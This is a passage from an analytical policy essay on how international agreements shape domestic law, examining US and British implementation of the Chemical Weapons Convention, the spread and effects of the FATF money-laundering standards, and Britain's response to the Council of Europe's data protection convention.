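Staying out of the Convention would have been expensive for the United States. The Convention bans exports of Schedule 1 chemicals to countries outside it, and from April 2000 it also banned trade with them in Schedule 2 chemicals. Exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries require a certificate of their intended use. If the United States had not ratified, these limits would have applied to trade with American companies, which the manufacturers' association estimated could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. This market-access pressure worked on a leading state partly because the affected companies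 asked their senators to ratify.

American banks in the 1980s wanted an international standard because they expected domestic regulation with or without one. Chemical companies did not expect the same, because Congress would not have opened their plants to foreign inspectors without a treaty. They supported the treaty despite the new burden because it was going to take effect whether or not the United States joined.

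### From signature to the first American declarations

Negotiators in Geneva settled the text in September 1992, and 130 states, including the United States and Britain, signed it the following January. The next steps took much longer:

| Step | Date | Time since signature |
|---|---|---|
| Britain passes its implementing act | April 1996 | 3 years 3 months |
| United States ratifies; Convention enters into force | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
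| United States passes its implementing act | October 1998 | 5 years 9 months |
| United States declares its chemical industry | Spring 2000 | Just over 7 years |

Britain followed the ordinary procedure of legislating before ratifying. Parliament passed the implementing act in April 1996 and the government ratified the convention in May, so British law was ready almost a year before the treaty's obligations took effect.

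President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in November 1993. Supporters postponed a vote planned for September 1996 because they feared they would lose it. By then the treaty was close to entering into force without the United States, because it needed only 65 ratifications and a 180-day wait. Hungary supplied the 65th ratification at the end of October, which set the date at 29 April 1997. If the United States had not ratified by then, it would initially have had no seat on the OPCW's governing council and no American inspectors on the organization's staff.

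The Senate consented on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. It attached 28 conditions and struck out five others that the White House had opposed. Two of those five would have delayed American ratification until Russia and several hostile states had joined. Without them, the United States could ratify before Russia, which held the world's largest stockpile and did not ratify until November.

The United States then became a party without the statute it needed. The Senate passed an implementing bill unanimously in May 1997, but the House attached it to a separate bill on sanctions over missile sales to Iran. Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998 because of the sanctions. Congress put the chemical weapons provisions into a large spending act that October. The delay had little to do with chemical weapons, but for 18 months it left the United States unable to make its companies comply.

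Detailed regulations took longer still. The president assigned duties to federal agencies in June 1999, and the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999) shows that the rules for industry were still proposals in July. The first industry declaration was due under the Convention in May 1997, but the United States did not make it until 2000. In the meantime, OPCW inspectors visited chemical plants in Europe and Japan but could not visit American ones, which caused resentment among governments that had complied on time.

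This delay partly supports people who doubt promises made before a law is in place. The United States missed its own deadline by about three years, even though it had done much to design the inspections. But other parties had enacted their laws and started their inspections, and the United States eventually complied.

### How the American act weakened the commitment

Implementing acts give legislatures a second chance to change what their government agreed to. The American act, as published in the U.S. Code, allows the president to refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Convention contains no such exception. Domestic law does not excuse a breach of a treaty, so a president who used this power to refuse a challenge inspection would put the United States in violation of the Convention.

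The act also prohibits inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country, in line with one of the Senate's conditions. Congress wanted to protect trade secrets, since a chemical sample can reveal how a company makes its product. The Convention itself allows analysis at approved laboratories abroad, so that other parties need not rely on a test done in the country under suspicion. Another provision, meant largely for paper manufacturers, exempted some by-products and waste from reporting and inspection. Steven Bowman describes critics' fear that other countries would copy the presidential veto, even if no president ever used it.

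Some American additions did fit the treaty. If an owner refuses entry, officials must get a search warrant, and the Convention allows for constitutional limits on searches. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* also allows companies to seek compensation from the American government if inspectors leak their secrets. An inspector responsible for a leak faces American sanctions for at least ten years, and the inspector's spouse and young children can lose the right to enter the country. These provisions made inspections more acceptable to companies without exempting anyone from them.

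The Supreme Court narrowed the act further in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. Bond took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online, and over several months spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. Haynes suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

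The act's text seemed to cover her. Its definition of a toxic chemical, taken from the Convention, includes any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and revenge is not a permitted purpose. Bond's lawyers argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault like hers, even to carry out a treaty. All nine justices agreed that her conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to take over ordinary crimes that the states already punish. The other three thought the act plainly covered Bond's conduct. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have held that Congress had no constitutional power to extend it that far.

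The decision did little direct damage to the treaty, because Pennsylvania could prosecute Bond for assault and the act still applies to terrorists and chemical warfare agents. The Court also left in place *Missouri v. Holland*, the 1920 ruling that Congress may pass laws to carry out a valid treaty. But the decision showed that an act can copy a treaty's words and still have a narrower effect, because domestic courts decide what those words mean.

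### How many parties have complete laws

Many other parties were slower than the United States. By the end of 2001, only 41% had told the OPCW what laws they had passed. In October 2003, the parties agreed on an action plan to speed up legislation. *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025) puts the share that had reported by then at about 60%. Only about a third of parties said their laws covered all the key areas.

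Progress since then has been substantial but slow. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists 107 parties with laws covering all the initial measures in 2013 and 130 in July 2025. The count was 118 in OPCW (2021) and 122 in OPCW (2022). The 130 are 67% of the 193 parties, though the earlier share is only roughly comparable because the criteria changed in 2013. Another 36 have partial laws, and 27 have passed none or have not reported any, 28 years after the treaty entered into force.

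All 23 parties to the Convention in Eastern Europe have complete implementing laws, as do 26 of the 29 in the group of Western states, but only 25 of the 52 in Africa do. China, India, Japan, Germany, Russia and the United States all have them. Most of the countries without complete laws have small chemical industries, so the totals understate how much of world chemical production the Convention covers. But a smuggler or terrorist group could operate from a country where making a chemical weapon is not a specific crime.

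More parties have enacted the convention's criminal prohibitions than its other requirements. By 2025, 153 parties reported that they had fully enacted the basic prohibitions. Only 118 reported complete rules giving inspectors access to plants, though many of the rest have no plants that need inspecting.

These figures are based on governments' own reports. Only nine of the 27 countries without laws answered the OPCW's 2025 request for an update, and the OPCW generally leaves a country's earlier rating unchanged when its government doesn't answer. The ratings also don't measure whether a state obeys the treaty, and a domestic law can exist without restraining a government that is willing to break the ban itself. Russia has a complete law, yet Britain concluded that Russian military intelligence officers used a Novichok-type nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

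After the Salisbury poisonings, the parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, with effect from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm for only 82 parties that the change had taken effect in domestic law. Some countries had copied the schedules into their statutes and had to amend them, while others refer to the treaty's current list. Kiribati's act (reproduced on PacLII, a database of Pacific law) defines the Convention to include any later amendment that becomes binding on the country. This avoids a new vote each time the list changes, but it lets an international decision alter domestic law.

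The reasons for delay are mostly mundane. The OPCW reports that some governments see the law as a low priority, that elections replace the ministers who understood it, and that small ministries have no one who can draft it. Of the 27 countries without laws, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, though some drafts have been stuck for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again.

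The OPCW therefore concentrates on practical help. In the year to July 2025, its staff reviewed legal texts for six countries, held forums where officials looked for gaps in their laws, and set up five new partnerships between national authorities. They also arranged for four decision-makers from one country to learn how to get a bill passed. This help suits governments that are willing but short of staff, and gives indifferent governments much less reason to act. Trade pressure helped persuade states to join the Convention but did little to make them pass laws afterwards, because the trade limits apply to countries outside the Convention and not to members that have failed to legislate.

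In 2004, United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 also required every country to pass laws prohibiting terrorists and other private groups from acquiring chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some of the laws passed since then are probably due as much to that resolution as to Article VII.

### How much of the law the treaty caused

Negotiators fixed the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention before Britain or the United States passed an implementing act. American officials had shaped that text, and in 1984 the United States proposed its own full draft treaty, which included short-notice inspections of suspected sites. But no American bill to inspect civilian plants preceded that draft.

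The implementing acts copy unusually clearly from the Convention. The American act repeats its three-part definition of a chemical weapon almost word for word and reproduces its schedules. Kiribati's act attaches the entire treaty. The explanatory statement given to Indian legislators, available on Indian Kanoon, presents India's law as a way to meet the country's obligations under the Convention. These texts also include the treaty's prohibitions and the duties that companies must meet.

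It is harder to establish what countries would have done without the treaty, and the answer differs between parts of the law. The United States would have kept its export controls and destroyed most of its old weapons anyway. It had also made using a chemical weapon a federal crime in 1996, before it ratified the treaty, in an anti-terrorism law passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. The 1998 act replaced that offence with a wider one that also covers making and possessing chemical weapons.

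Japan is a similar case. In March 1995 the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, and within weeks parliament passed both a law to implement the Convention and a separate law against sarin. Japan would almost certainly have outlawed private production of nerve gas after the attack, even without a treaty. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not parties to the Convention, and each has unusual security problems, so they offer little help as a comparison.

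The evidence is much stronger for the industry rules. Neither the Tokyo attack nor the Oklahoma City bombing gave legislatures a reason to make paint and pesticide companies report to the OPCW in The Hague. No country could have required its companies to admit OPCW inspectors before the Convention created the organization.

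## The FATF recommendations on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issues recommendations on preventing money laundering, which means disguising the origin of criminal money so that its owners can spend or invest it safely. Like the Basel standards, the recommendations are soft law and do not legally bind anyone, but following them usually requires a vote in the legislature because it involves creating new crimes. A government that ignores them may find that foreign banks stop dealing with its country's banks, whereas a country that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention and never passes the required law faces almost no penalty.

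### American laws and the first forty recommendations

G7 leaders created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989, mainly to combat the laundering of drug money. According to FATF's *30 Years* (2019), an official history, the United Nations had estimated that drug trafficking brought in $300 billion worldwide in 1987, and this money disappeared into the financial system once it crossed a border. The G7 countries and the European Commission brought in eight more countries, among them Switzerland, Luxembourg and Australia. In April 1990 the FATF issued forty recommendations.

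Under these recommendations, governments should make laundering drug money a crime and stop bank secrecy from blocking investigations. Banks should identify their customers, refuse anonymous accounts and keep records for at least five years. The law should permit or require banks to report customers whose money they suspect comes from crime.

The United States already had much of this. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Many banks neglected the reports until 1985, when the Bank of Boston admitted failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks. The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 then made laundering itself a federal crime. In 1988 Congress told the Treasury to negotiate with other countries about keeping records of large dollar transactions, and allowed the president to shut uncooperative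 countries' banks out of American payment systems. As with bank capital, Congress legislated at home and then pushed other countries to follow.

The recommendations drew on more than American law. The American system relied on automatic reports of large cash payments, while the FATF put more emphasis on banks knowing their customers. Swiss banks had promised to do this in a 1977 agreement with their central bank. Congress did not give the Treasury a general power to require reports of suspicious transactions until 1992.

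Before the FATF issued its recommendations, governments had adopted a United Nations convention against drug trafficking in December 1988 that required each party to make laundering drug money a crime. In its first recommendation, the FATF told countries to ratify it. By then the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Australia had already made such laundering a crime. Japan did so in 1991, Germany in 1992 and Austria in 1993. In these three founding members, the international standard came before the domestic law, but all three had also signed the convention, so their laws cannot be credited to the FATF alone.

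The rules for banks are better evidence of the FATF's influence, because the convention says very little about banks' duties. In 1991 the European Community adopted a directive that required banks in its member states to check customers' identities and report suspicions, and its preamble cites the FATF's recommendations. Few countries outside the founding group had comparable rules before 1990, so the FATF spread an altered version of an American prototype.

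### From evaluation to listing

The FATF began monitoring its members in 1991, at first by asking them to assess themselves. It soon added mutual evaluations, in which officials from several countries examine another country's laws and how it applies them. The FATF has only 40 members, but nine regional bodies now evaluate countries outside it in the same way, so the system covers 205 countries and territories.

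Evaluators read the country's laws, then spend about two weeks there interviewing officials, police and banks. They rate the laws as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the forty recommendations. In 2013 the FATF added a second set of ratings for results. Evaluators rate the country's effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers and whether courts confiscate criminal money.

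In the round of evaluations that followed the 2013 change, a country entered a further procedure if it was rated partially compliant or worse on 20 or more recommendations, or low on six or more outcomes. It then usually had a year's observation period to fix the problems. If it made too little progress, the FATF agreed an action plan with its government and put the country on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list.

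To leave the list, a government must complete its plan and pass an on-site visit. Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left in October 2026 after two to four years on it, which reduced the list from 22 to 18, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Vietnam remains on the list, and all the deadlines in its plan expired in May 2025. The FATF has warned that it will consider further steps if Vietnam makes no concrete progress by February 2027.

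A second list, commonly called the blacklist, contains countries with serious failings. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) lists Iran, North Korea and Myanmar as its current members. The FATF asks other governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as restricting financial dealings with them. For Myanmar it asks only for enhanced due diligence, meaning more thorough checks on customers and payments.

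Some countries write the blacklist directly into their own law. British regulations require banks and other firms to make these extra checks on any customer established in a blacklisted country. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) directs firms to the FATF's own list, which can change three times a year. A FATF decision can therefore alter the duties of British firms without a vote in Parliament.

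The FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries, but banks still react to the list. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas tells the firms it supervises that no extra checks are called for, but encourages them to consider the list when they assess risk (*Financial Action Task Force Public Statement*, 2026). A large bank earns little from handling dollar payments for a bank in a small, poor country, and it may face large fines if the money turns out to come from crime. HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 after Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. Dropping the customer can be cheaper than checking every payment.

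### The first blacklist, 2000 to 2006

The FATF's first attempt at listing was much rougher. In 2000 and 2001 it examined 47 non-member countries and territories and named 23 of them "non-cooperative". It named the first 15 in June 2000, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia, and eight more in 2001, including Hungary, Indonesia and Nigeria.

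Many of these governments legislated quickly. The Bahamas passed new financial laws by the end of 2000 and left the list in June 2001, together with the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama. The Philippines provides especially clear evidence that outside pressure produced a law. It had no law against money laundering when the FATF listed it. The FATF threatened countermeasures unless the country passed one by 30 September 2001, and the president signed an act on 29 September. The FATF judged that act inadequate and threatened countermeasures again, and the Philippine Congress strengthened it in March 2003.

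The FATF asked for countermeasures against only three of the 23 jurisdictions on its list: Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. Countermeasures against Ukraine began in December 2002, and the FATF lifted them in February 2003 after Ukraine's parliament amended the country's laws. Myanmar was the last country to leave the list, in October 2006.

By then the FATF had given up this method. The listed governments complained that a club of mostly rich countries was judging outsiders by rules they had not helped to write, and that it had exempted its own members. The IMF and the World Bank were also uneasy about coercing their member countries. In 2002 the two institutions agreed to help evaluate countries against the FATF's standard, and the FATF stopped adding names to its list. The modern lists, which date from the late 2000s, are based on evaluations that FATF members also undergo.

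### Why countries adopted laws they had little use for

Jason Sharman (2008), in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion*, asked why so many developing countries had adopted the full set of FATF recommendations. They had little evidence that the policy reduced crime, and it was expensive for small governments. Many of these countries also had few banks and mostly cash economies. Drawing on interviews with officials and observation of meetings, Sharman argued that the governments' decisions did not come from studying the policy and concluding that it would help them.

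He described three other processes. The first was coercion through the blacklist. The second was imitation, because having such laws had become part of what a respectable modern state does. The third was competition, in which offshore financial centres adopted the rules because they feared losing investors and foreign banks to rivals with a better reputation. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 10,000 people, passed a new money-laundering act in 2008, when it had no working bank.

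Sharman's account suggests that an international standard can spread widely without convincing the countries that adopt it. It also helps explain why many of the resulting laws have had little effect, since a government that mainly wants to avoid a bad reputation has little reason to do more than pass the law. However, his evidence comes largely from small states, and some larger countries had serious laundering problems.

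### Does grey-listing frighten investors?

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) gives the best-known explanation of how the modern lists work. Morse argues that banks and investors use the lists to judge risk and may restrict capital to the countries named. The threat of losing capital gives governments a reason to change their laws, so in her account the FATF doesn't need the power to punish them itself.

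If she is right, less money should flow into a country after the FATF lists it. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) tested this with quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 economies, mostly emerging and developing countries. But a country with weak financial laws often has other problems that deter investors, such as a bad credit rating. A researcher who leaves these out will overestimate the grey list's effect, but there are too many possible factors to include them all.

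Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, including growth forecasts, exchange rates, American interest rates and combinations of these. They used a machine-learning method called lasso, which discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to find what predicted capital inflows and again to find what predicted grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of grey-listing with an ordinary regression that controlled for every variable kept in either step.

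Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. The data are quarterly, so a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and bank lending all fell. The estimate is 4.8% when the shortest period tested around the listing is counted as part of the event, and 8.2% with the longest. It also rests on few cases, because missing data left only 28 grey-listed countries in the main analysis, and fewer than 1% of the observations fell in a listing period.

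In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a much smaller effect. They estimated that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from what investors had already learned during the evaluation, and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the FATF published its decision. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss. Banks that have closed their accounts with a country's banks may not reopen them, because doing so costs money.

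Other studies disagree about whether listing has any effect. Kida and Paetzold recount that one study of payment messages between banks found that listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments, while a study of 38 tax havens found no systematic effect. Morse found that growth in cross-border bank lending fell by 15 to 16%, but her sample had only ten grey-listed countries. The results in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) cast doubt on the whole market explanation. Grey-listing probably does reduce inflows to the average developing country, but nobody has measured the loss reliably.

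How governments respond matters more than the size of the loss to the question of whether agreements lead to laws. Morse also studied when countries made it a crime to finance terrorism, as the FATF has recommended since October 2001. She found that listed countries were more likely to pass such a law than similar unlisted countries. Her comparison probably understates the effect of the lists, because some countries legislate during the observation period to avoid being listed.

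The history of terrorist financing laws also helps to separate the effect of the FATF's lists from that of other pressures. In September 2001 the United Nations Security Council passed a legally binding resolution ordering every state to make financing terrorism a crime. Years later many states, including Thailand, had still not done so adequately. The FATF moved Thailand to a more severe list in February 2012, parliament passed a law on terrorist financing about a year later, and Thailand was off the lists by June 2013. The FATF's non-binding standard, backed by a public list, achieved more in Thailand than the Security Council's order, which carried no credible penalty.

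Governments may also legislate because they expect investors to leave, whether or not investors would. A finance minister facing a possible grey-listing cannot know which of these studies is right, so the cautious choice is to pass the law. This could explain why the lists change laws even if their measured effect on capital is small.

### Extending the standard to crypto-assets

Crypto-assets are digital tokens, such as bitcoin, that people can send to one another without a bank. Bitcoin began in 2009, and by the mid-2010s criminals were using it to collect ransoms and sell drugs. In October 2018 the FATF amended its Recommendation 15, on new technologies, to cover companies that exchange, transfer or store crypto-assets for customers. In June 2019 it issued a note requiring countries to license or register these companies, supervise them and make them check their customers.

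The most demanding part is the "travel rule". When a customer of one exchange sends crypto-assets to a customer of another, the first exchange must give the second both customers' names and identifying details of the sender, such as a physical address. Banks already did this for wire transfers. Bitcoin's network has no place for such details, so exchanges had to build separate systems to share them.

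The FATF's travel rule for crypto-assets again had a domestic precedent. The United States had applied a travel rule to banks since 1996, and in May 2019, a month before the FATF's note, the Treasury confirmed that it also covered crypto companies. Japan had been licensing exchanges since 2017. Most other governments had no travel rule for crypto-assets before the FATF adopted one. Britain's took effect in September 2023. The European Union passed its version that year and applied it from the end of 2024, more than five years after the FATF's note.

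The FATF surveys countries each year about their progress. FATF (2026) gives these figures in its seventh report on crypto-assets, published in July:

| Year of survey | Countries with a travel-rule law | Countries answering the question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 90 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 | 94 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 | 117 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 | 109 | 83% |

The last figure overstates progress. The share rose by ten points in a year partly because fewer countries answered the question, and only six more reported a law. The survey did not put the question to countries that had banned crypto companies or not yet decided what to do about them, and another 58 of the 205 countries and territories in the FATF's network did not reply. The 91 that reported a law are 44% of the network. Even so, at least 91 legislatures or regulators adopted a technical rule within seven years, which is fast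 by the standards of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91 countries with a law, 55 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action over it. The survey relies on what governments say about themselves, and outside evaluators have been less favourable. They have rated 149 countries on Recommendation 15 and found one compliant and 51 largely compliant. Most of the rest were partially compliant, and 33 were non-compliant. Of the governments that answered a question about licences, 73% said they required them, but evaluators were satisfied with the licensing rules of only 40% of the countries they had assessed.

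The FATF allows governments to ban crypto companies, and some have. In the 2026 survey, 21 countries had a full ban and 12 had a partial one. A ban is easy to enact but hard to enforce against companies that reach customers online from abroad. Only six of these 33 countries were at least largely compliant.

The standard works worst where no company is clearly in charge. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, lets people trade and lend crypto-assets through software that runs on many computers. The FATF's rules cover these services only if a person or company controls them, and it is often hard to find out who does. Only four countries told the FATF that they require DeFi services to have a licence or registration, and two had issued one.

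In October 2026 the FATF decided to start special reviews of countries with large crypto markets. 品傳媒 reports that the FATF has not named the countries or explained how it will choose them, and that it plans to publish the first results in June 2027.

### Plenty of laws, little confiscated money

Critics mostly accept that the FATF has changed the world's laws but doubt that it has reduced crime. The FATF's own figures support them. In a 2022 report on its evaluations, it found that the share of countries with satisfactory laws had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%. But 97% of the countries evaluated had only low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other businesses prevented laundering.

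In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies for clients verify who the customer is, as the FATF's standard calls for. Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms in about 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens, which the FATF had pressed hardest, obeyed the rule more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The pressure may therefore have improved practice as well as law where the FATF applied it.

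Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the rules deprive criminals of less than 0.1% of their money and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover. Both figures depend on guesses about how much criminal money exists, and they leave out crimes that people never commit because the profits would be too hard to hide. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), from a coalition of public agencies, banks and campaign groups, acknowledges that nobody measures this preventive effect. It also puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with small recorded confiscations. After 36 years, the evidence still does not establish whether the system deters crime.

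The FATF has responded by judging countries more by results. It adopted the first two reports of a new round of evaluations in October 2025 (FATF 2025). Lagarda and Verastegui note that this round gives more weight to effectiveness, which may be harder to achieve than good laws. Each country now receives a list of the most important improvements to make within three years. It is too early to know whether governments will meet these deadlines.

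### Harm to charities and poor countries

The standard has also hurt people who do not launder money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FATF described charities as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists and told governments to review their laws on them. Some governments used this guidance as an excuse to control critics. In December 2020 Türkiye passed a law, ostensibly about financing weapons of mass destruction, that allowed the interior minister to suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. Banks have also delayed or refused payments to aid groups working in places such as Syria.

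The FATF dropped the phrase about vulnerability in 2016, and in 2023 it told governments to limit their measures to charities at real risk. It also urged Türkiye to take this narrower approach. In June 2026, it changed Recommendation 6 so that sanctions against terrorists do not block humanitarian aid (FATF, 2026). The Security Council had made a similar exemption in its own sanctions in 2022. These changes came slowly, and a government that wants to harass charities can still quote the old justification.

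Banks' retreat from poor countries is harder to fix because the fear that makes the lists work also drives banks away. The number of banks offering cross-border accounts to other banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. When a small country loses access to these accounts, migrants pay more to send money home and local firms struggle to pay for imports. Money-laundering rules are only one cause, since banks were also cutting unprofitable business after the financial crisis.

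In October 2024 the FATF decided that it would normally leave the world's least developed countries out of the listing procedure unless they posed a significant risk. In February 2025 it changed Recommendation 1 to encourage simpler customer checks where the risk is low, so that banks need not turn away people with little money or few documents. It has since admitted the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of regulators from 83 developing economies, as an observer. Britain has also relaxed its rules. Since June 2026 it has required automatic extra checks only for blacklisted countries, whereas before it also required them for countries on the grey list.

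### Who judges the judges

Most of the countries that must follow the recommendations have no vote on them. The FATF's 40 members decide by consensus, and a country they list cannot appeal to a court. Most of the 22 jurisdictions on the FATF's grey list of June 2026 were poorer countries such as Haiti, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen, though the list also included wealthy Monaco and Kuwait (*Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026).

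The FATF has given outsiders more of a voice, but not a vote. Jamaica and Nigeria attended its June 2026 meeting as guests from regional bodies, representing themselves, and the chairs of those bodies now sit on a new advisory group. In fairness to the FATF, it also lists its own members. Türkiye was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025, though the FATF has never listed a G7 country.

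American company law shows the limits of this pressure. Evaluators criticised the United States in 2006 and 2016 for letting people form companies without telling the government who really owned them. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 and required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury. The FATF raised the American rating in 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which meant nearly all the companies the act had covered. A small country that did this would risk losing its links with foreign banks, but banks elsewhere cannot easily stop dealing with the United States because they need American banks to make payments in dollars.

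## The European data protection convention and Britain's 1984 Act

Fear of losing foreign business also pushed Britain to legislate, though it was much richer than most countries on the FATF's lists. In the early 1980s Britain had no general law on how companies and public bodies could use personal information held on computers. Several of its neighbours had such laws and could stop companies there from sending personal data to Britain. A treaty offered a way to remove this risk, provided Britain passed its own law.

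### The first national laws

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. Anyone who wanted to set up a computerised file on people needed special permission under the Swedish act, according to Lars Ilshammar's study of the debate behind it. A new Data Inspection Board enforced the rules. By 1980 Austria, Denmark, France, West Germany, Luxembourg and Norway had data protection laws too.

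A company could escape these laws by sending its files to a computer in a country that had none. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) called such countries "data havens". Some governments had responded by requiring a licence to export personal data.

Licences of this kind could hurt Britain, where computer bureaux processed records for foreign customers and multinational companies moved staff and customer files across borders. But governments had rarely used them against Britain. In October 1980 the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told MPs that seven countries had laws that could allow restrictions on such transfers (Hansard, 1980). He knew of only two refusals, both in Sweden in 1974.

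### What Convention 108 required

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, that has since written a convention on AI as well. In 1973 and 1974 its member governments adopted two non-binding resolutions on computerised files, one for companies and one for public bodies. Six of the seven national laws came after both resolutions and followed similar principles. The resolutions appear to have led to legislation, but governments also had domestic reasons to act. In France, for example, a plan to link the state's files on citizens caused a public outcry in 1974.

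Experts from the member governments then drafted a treaty, and a British expert chaired their committee for part of the work. They considered letting each country keep its own standards and refuse to process foreigners' data in ways that their home country's law prohibited. They chose common principles instead, because they thought everyone should have basically the same rights.

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), usually called Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981. It requires organisations to collect personal data fairly, store it for specified purposes, keep it accurate and secure, and hold it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. People must be able to find out what information a file contains about them and have errors corrected. States may make exceptions for purposes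 such as national security, tax collection and fighting crime.

Article 4 requires each state to have these principles in its domestic law by the day the Convention takes effect for that state. The Convention takes effect three to four months after ratification, so a state could in theory ratify first and finish its law in the interval. British ministers took the more cautious view that they could not ratify until Parliament had legislated.

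In return, Article 12 protects the flow of data between parties. A party may not ban exports of personal data to another party, or require special permission for them, solely to protect privacy. It may still restrict types of data that its own law specially protects, unless the other country protects them equally well. It may also block transfers that pass through another party to a country outside the Convention.

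The Convention let each party decide whether to restrict data transfers to countries outside it. McBride (1984), in *Citizen's Privacy and Data Banks*, wrote that it did not permit transfers to countries without comparable laws, but the treaty text contains no such ban. The threat to Britain's data transfers therefore came from its neighbours' own laws, and joining the Convention would largely remove it.

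### Why Britain took so long

British governments had been studying the problem for years. In 1972 a committee under Kenneth Younger proposed ten principles for handling personal information on computers. Another committee, under Norman Lindop, received 307 submissions and reported in 1978. It recommended an independent authority with the power to inspect computer systems, and legally binding codes of practice for about 50 different sectors.

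The Conservative government that took office in 1979 disliked creating new public bodies, and Whitelaw estimated that Lindop's scheme could cost several million pounds. In December 1980 Whitelaw's junior minister, Timothy Raison, pointed out that states faced no deadline for signing the Convention (Hansard, 1980). Britain voted for the text but did not sign it when it opened for signature in January 1981. Raison said this was because the government first had to decide whether Britain should have data protection rules at all (Hansard, 1981).

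Businesses were pressing the government to decide. As early as June 1980 Whitelaw said he was conscious of British firms' concern about foreign restrictions and promised to take it fully into account (Hansard, 1980). In January 1982 the Labour MP Michael Meacher introduced his own bill to follow the Convention. He cited a warning from a director of Lucas Industries, a large engineering company, that the balance of payments would "suffer dramatically" if British industry could not move data freely (Hansard, 1982). McBride describes an "unholy alliance" between the computer industry and the National Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigned for privacy.

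On 19 March 1981, seven weeks after the Convention opened for signature, Whitelaw announced that the government had decided in principle to legislate. He said the law would allow Britain to ratify the Convention and endorse similar guidelines from the OECD (Hansard, 1981). He also ruled out an independent authority. Britain signed the Convention in May 1981, but the first bill did not reach Parliament until December 1982, and the general election of June 1983 ended its passage. A revised bill became the Data Protection Act in July 1984.

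### What ministers told Parliament

Ministers consistently said the bill was meant to reassure people who worried about what computers might reveal, and to protect trade. They admitted that they knew of few abuses. In the Commons debate of April 1983 (Hansard 1983), Whitelaw said that the risk of foreign restrictions would compel Britain to legislate even if the government were not already convinced that a law was right. "We must not allow any excuse for sanctions against the United Kingdom," he told MPs.

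Lord Hailsham, the Lord Chancellor, had warned the House of Lords that January that countries with data protection laws would inevitably restrict exports to countries without them (Hansard (1983)). When the Lords debated the second bill in July, Lord Elton, a Home Office minister, called ratification a "hallmark of respectability" and said that jobs depended on it (Hansard (1983)). Leon Brittan, Whitelaw's successor, told the Commons in January 1984 that ratification "must be the central target of the legislation" and would admit Britain to a "European data protection club" (Hansard, *Data Protection Bill*).

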